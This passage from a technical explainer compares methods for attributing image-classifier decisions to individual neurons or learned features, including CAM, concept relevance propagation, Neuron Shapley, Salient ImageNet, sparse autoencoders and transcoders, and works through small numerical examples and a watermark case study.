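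Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the method with examples but don't measure how often the names fit the decision. The bottom five names are also easy to misread. They take a strongly negative weight to mean that the absence of a concept raises the class score, but this is true only in comparison with an image that contains the concept. If a photograph of a bookstore contains no sky, the sky neuron is probably inactive and has no effect on the score. Its weight indicates how the score would change if the neuron became active.

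### Weight and contribution

In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the weights are the same for every image, so this method would print the same names for every image of a bookstore. Multiplying each weight by the neuron's mean activation lets the ranking vary between images. The table applies both rankings to the three-neuron "dog" network from the background section, whose neuron names are invented. One photograph shows a dog from behind, and the other shows a dog swimming towards the camera.

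| Neuron | Weight | Mean activation, from behind | Contribution, from behind | Mean activation, swimming | Contribution, swimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "snout" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| B, "fur" | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, "water" | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Class score | | | 5 | | 4.5 |

Ranking by weight puts "snout" first and "water" last for both photographs. Ranking by contribution puts "fur" first for the dog seen from behind, where "water" made no difference. For the swimming dog, almost all the evidence came from "snout", and "water" lowered the score by 2.

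The contributions add up to the class score because the network is so simple. With fully connected layers, averaging the gradients distorts the contributions. In the earlier two-neuron example, neuron 1 had a weight of 1 and a total activation of 6. Multiplying these gives a contribution of 6, but the neuron added only 4 to the score. HiResCAM's values for the neuron correctly add up to 4.

Recent methods differ in which of these quantities they use. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) ranks neurons separately for each image, using gradients, activations and local contrast. It drops every neuron whose total isn't positive, then merges the remaining feature maps into a single heatmap. This would remove "water" from the explanation of the swimming dog. *TextCAM* (2025) turns neuron weights into text and accepts weights from any class activation mapping method. Weights from the original CAM are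 parameters of the network's last layer, so they alone can't produce different text for two photographs of the same class.

### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues keep the neurons apart all the way back to the pixels. Their method, concept relevance propagation, extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. The rule for passing relevance from neuron j to neuron i in the layer before it is

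$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight that connects it to j, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all of j's inputs. The formula treats each position in a feature map separately. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5.

Achtibat and colleagues add a filter to this process:

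1. Trace the class score back to a chosen layer and add up each neuron's relevance over its feature map. This ranks the neurons for this prediction.
2. Keep the relevance of one neuron, set the relevance of all others in the layer to zero, and continue back to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for that neuron alone.
3. Repeat the second step for the other top neurons.
4. Find other images in which each neuron was highly relevant to the class, and crop them to the parts that mattered.

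In the "dog" network, the first step gives exactly the contributions in the table, so the ranking changes with the image. The shares also add up at every layer. But the rule for dividing relevance is a choice, and a large share doesn't prove that the prediction would change without the neuron, which has to be tested by ablation.

The fourth step selects images by relevance instead of activation, because a neuron can be very active without affecting the label. For the neurons that responded to the watermark on the photograph of a safe, the top-activating images suggested only that they detected white strokes. The images chosen by relevance showed that the network mostly used these neurons to detect written characters. Selecting by relevance can also give one neuron different example images for different classes, which selecting by activation doesn't do.

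In the user study with the black border, the neuron explanations had a statistically significant advantage over Grad-CAM, although each group had only 25 people. Participants' confidence did not reflect their accuracy. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but the least accurate, while those who saw the neuron explanations reported about 76% confidence.

A person still has to look at the example images and name each neuron. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automates part of this work. It collects example images for every component of a network and uses a model such as CLIP to place the components in a searchable space. An investigator could then search for "watermark" instead of opening hundreds of sets of pictures.

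### Neuron Shapley

Gradients and single ablations can miss redundant neurons, as they did in the earlier network with the class score min(1, a₁ + a₂) when both activations were 1. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) addresses this by measuring each neuron's effect with many different groups of other neurons present.

Suppose both neurons start switched off. Switching on neuron 1 raises the score from 0 to 1, and switching on neuron 2 afterwards adds nothing. In the opposite order, neuron 2 gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each neuron 0.5. For a network with n neurons, the general formula is

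$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_S \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over every group S of neurons that doesn't include neuron i. V(S) is the network's performance when the neurons in S work normally and the others stay fixed at their average output. The divisor is the number of groups of the same size as S, so every group size counts equally.

This is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a reward among people who worked together. Apart from requiring that the values add up to the network's total performance, Ghorbani and Zou give three reasons for choosing it:

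- A neuron that never changes the performance gets zero.
- Two neurons that are interchangeable in every group get the same value.
- If the performance measure is a sum of two others, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for those two.

They show that no other formula meets all these conditions. But the formula doesn't distinguish redundant neurons from neurons that only work together. If the score were 1 with both neurons and 0 with either one alone, each would again get 0.5.

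Ghorbani and Zou tested several networks, including Inception-v3, which has 17,216 neurons, far too many to compute the full sum. They instead remove neurons one at a time in random order, record each drop in performance and average the results over many orders. They stop each run once the network performs so badly that further removals hardly matter. They also concentrate the sampling on neurons whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. Each shortcut reduces the computation by roughly a factor of ten.

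A few neurons mattered a great deal. Removing the top 10 lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random neurons had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for neurons specific to one class, leaving out those that mattered most to overall accuracy. Without the top 10 for "carousel", the network recognised 20% of carousels. When they instead chose the neurons to remove by conductance, an extension of integrated gradients, it recognised 64%. One of the critical neurons for "dumbbell" responds to the shape of dumbbells, and another responds to people with bare arms, who often appear in the same photographs.

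The scores can also identify neurons that lower a network's accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou looked for such neurons in a network that classifies faces as male or female, using a dataset balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing these neurons raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and accuracy on the whole dataset from 84.9% to 91.7%. They had chosen the neurons for their effect on this dataset, so a different collection of faces would be a stricter test.

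All these results describe performance over many images, but the formula also works for one decision if V is the class score for one photograph. The calculation is slow, because going through all the neurons of Inception-v3 in one order can take up to 17,216 runs of the network, and a reliable average requires many orders. Concept relevance propagation takes about as long as a backward pass, so a practical compromise is to use it to select a few dozen neurons and then test those in groups.

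### Asking people which neurons a class should use

None of these scores shows whether a network ought to use a neuron. A neuron for water may contribute strongly to "drake", but a person has to know that water isn't part of a duck to judge this a fault. Singla and Feizi (2021) collected such judgements in *Salient ImageNet*. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it.

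They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning one trained on images altered to mislead it. Earlier work had found the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. For each class, they averaged every neuron's activation over the training images that the network assigned to the class, then multiplied the average by the neuron's weight. For the two dog photographs in the table, this gives 4 for "snout", 1.75 for "fur" and −1 for "water". The result describes the class as a whole and does not show that fur mattered most in one of the photographs.

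Singla and Feizi took the top five neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes. Five online workers judged each neuron from five photographs that strongly activated it, along with heatmaps and versions of the photographs altered to activate it more. The altered versions help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one photograph, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and altering the photograph to increase the neuron's activation changed the wires.

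The workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. To check whether five photographs were enough, Singla and Feizi took the 65 most activating images from the class for each spurious neuron. Other workers compared the top five of these with the bottom five. For 95% of the neurons, a majority judged that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both groups.

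Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps as masks to test other networks. They added mild noise to the marked regions and measured the loss of accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise in a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region.

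The noise test is essential because the neurons come from a different network, and a "water" neuron in the adversarially trained network doesn't show that the ordinary ResNet-50 has one. The ordinary network's loss of accuracy in the test shows that it is sensitive to the watery region, but not which of its neurons are responsible. Looking at only five neurons per class also misses some cues, since spurious neurons were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher. Singla and Feizi add that the method may fail for cues without a visible location.

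### Attributing a decision to learned features

If neurons are the wrong units for an explanation, researchers can apply the same calculations to the features of a sparse autoencoder. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trains one on the averaged feature maps of a ten-class ResNet-18, then uses Grad-FAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, to produce a separate heatmap for each learned feature.

Flovik tried this on a picture of a church and a golf ball, which the network labelled "church". The Grad-CAM heatmap mainly highlighted the church tower. The Grad-FAM heatmaps showed that one feature was active on the church building, another on the golf ball and a third on the tower. Suppressing the "church" feature changed the label to "golf ball", and so did strengthening the "golf ball" feature.

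This links the features to the decision, but a feature that corresponds to a whole class doesn't explain much. Saying that the network predicted "church" because its church feature was active doesn't explain what made the building look like a church. The "tower" feature is more informative. Across the test images, suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, but left accuracy on churches almost unchanged. A heatmap can therefore be bright over a church tower even if the network could recognize the church without it.

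To suppress a feature, Flovik shrinks the last layer's weights for each neuron in proportion to that neuron's share in the feature. The lower the suppression strength needed to bring a photograph's class score to zero, the more that score depends on the feature. Suppose a neuron with a share of 0.5 adds 4 to the score, and a neuron with no share subtracts 1. At a strength of 1.5, the first neuron's weight shrinks by 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, so it adds only 1 and the score falls to zero. But shrinking a neuron's weights also affects other features that use the same neuron. Suppressing "tower" slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws, which Flovik attributes to a false association the network had learned, though shared neurons could also explain it.

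*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds the autoencoder into the network. The later layers receive only the reconstructed activations, so nothing the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can affect the class score. All the other layers are B-cos layers, whose output equals the input multiplied by weights that depend on that input. For any one image, the class score therefore splits exactly into contributions from the learned features, and each feature's activation splits exactly into contributions from the pixels. In the paper's example, the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

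This combines the "what" and the "where" without the approximations in Grad-CAM. But it explains a network built for the purpose, so it can't help someone investigate an existing VGG-16. An exact sum also doesn't predict the effect of removing a feature. If the yellow disappeared, the weights on the other features could change too, and the score might fall by more or less than 4.3%.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to models that process both images and text. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a part of the network computes from its input. For a single prompt, the method draws a graph from the input through the active features to the output. The strength of each link is the activation of the feature it starts from times a weight, the same kind of product as in the "dog" table. Human experts then pick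 out the important paths. The graph describes a replacement model built from the transcoders, so conclusions drawn from it need testing on the original model.

Combining features into a heatmap can easily lose the extra detail again. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates how much each learned feature contributed to one word of a caption, then adds up the contributions of all features at each image patch. The resulting heatmap can show which patches mattered for the word "red", but not which features contributed there.

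### Investigating a watermark

The watermark on the photograph of a safe shows what an investigator can do with each type of explanation. From the heatmap alone, they could conclude that something in the highlighted band probably counted towards "safe", and could cover the band to see whether the score falls. If they noticed the faint text, they could also look for it in other pictures of safes, but the heatmap would give them no reason to check pictures of whistles or mops.

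Suppose the investigator instead starts from a description of neuron 361 as a detector of white strokes. They would know that the network can respond to printed text, and they could search the training images for text. But they would have no particular reason to choose this neuron out of hundreds, or to suspect that the neuron affected the label "safe".

Achtibat and colleagues combined the two by adding up each neuron's relevance only inside the band. Neuron 361 was among the six most relevant there. They could then ablate specific neurons on this photograph and look for them in other classes. Neuron 361's heatmaps for pictures of whistles, mops and other objects confirmed that its relevance came from watermarks, some of them hard to see.

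The joined explanation also affects how to repair the network. Because neuron 361 helps the network recognise pumas and spiderwebs, Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the classes that misuse it. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, this could mean setting the neuron's weight for "whistle" to zero and leaving its weight for "puma" alone. The correction is harder in VGG-16, which has several layers between the neuron and the output. In either case, the investigator should measure accuracy on whistles with and without watermarks after the correction.

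The investigation began with a photograph whose heatmap looked odd, but finding such a photograph among a million is a separate problem. One way is to cluster the heatmaps. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) starts from the network instead. For each class, it finds the learned concept that most influences the class score, then compares how strongly other concepts feed into that concept with how often they appear alongside it. In the transformer ViT-B/16, this method found candidate spurious cues for "freight car" and "hummingbird" without human labels. A person still has to decide whether a cue is a fault, as the workers did for *Salient ImageNet*.
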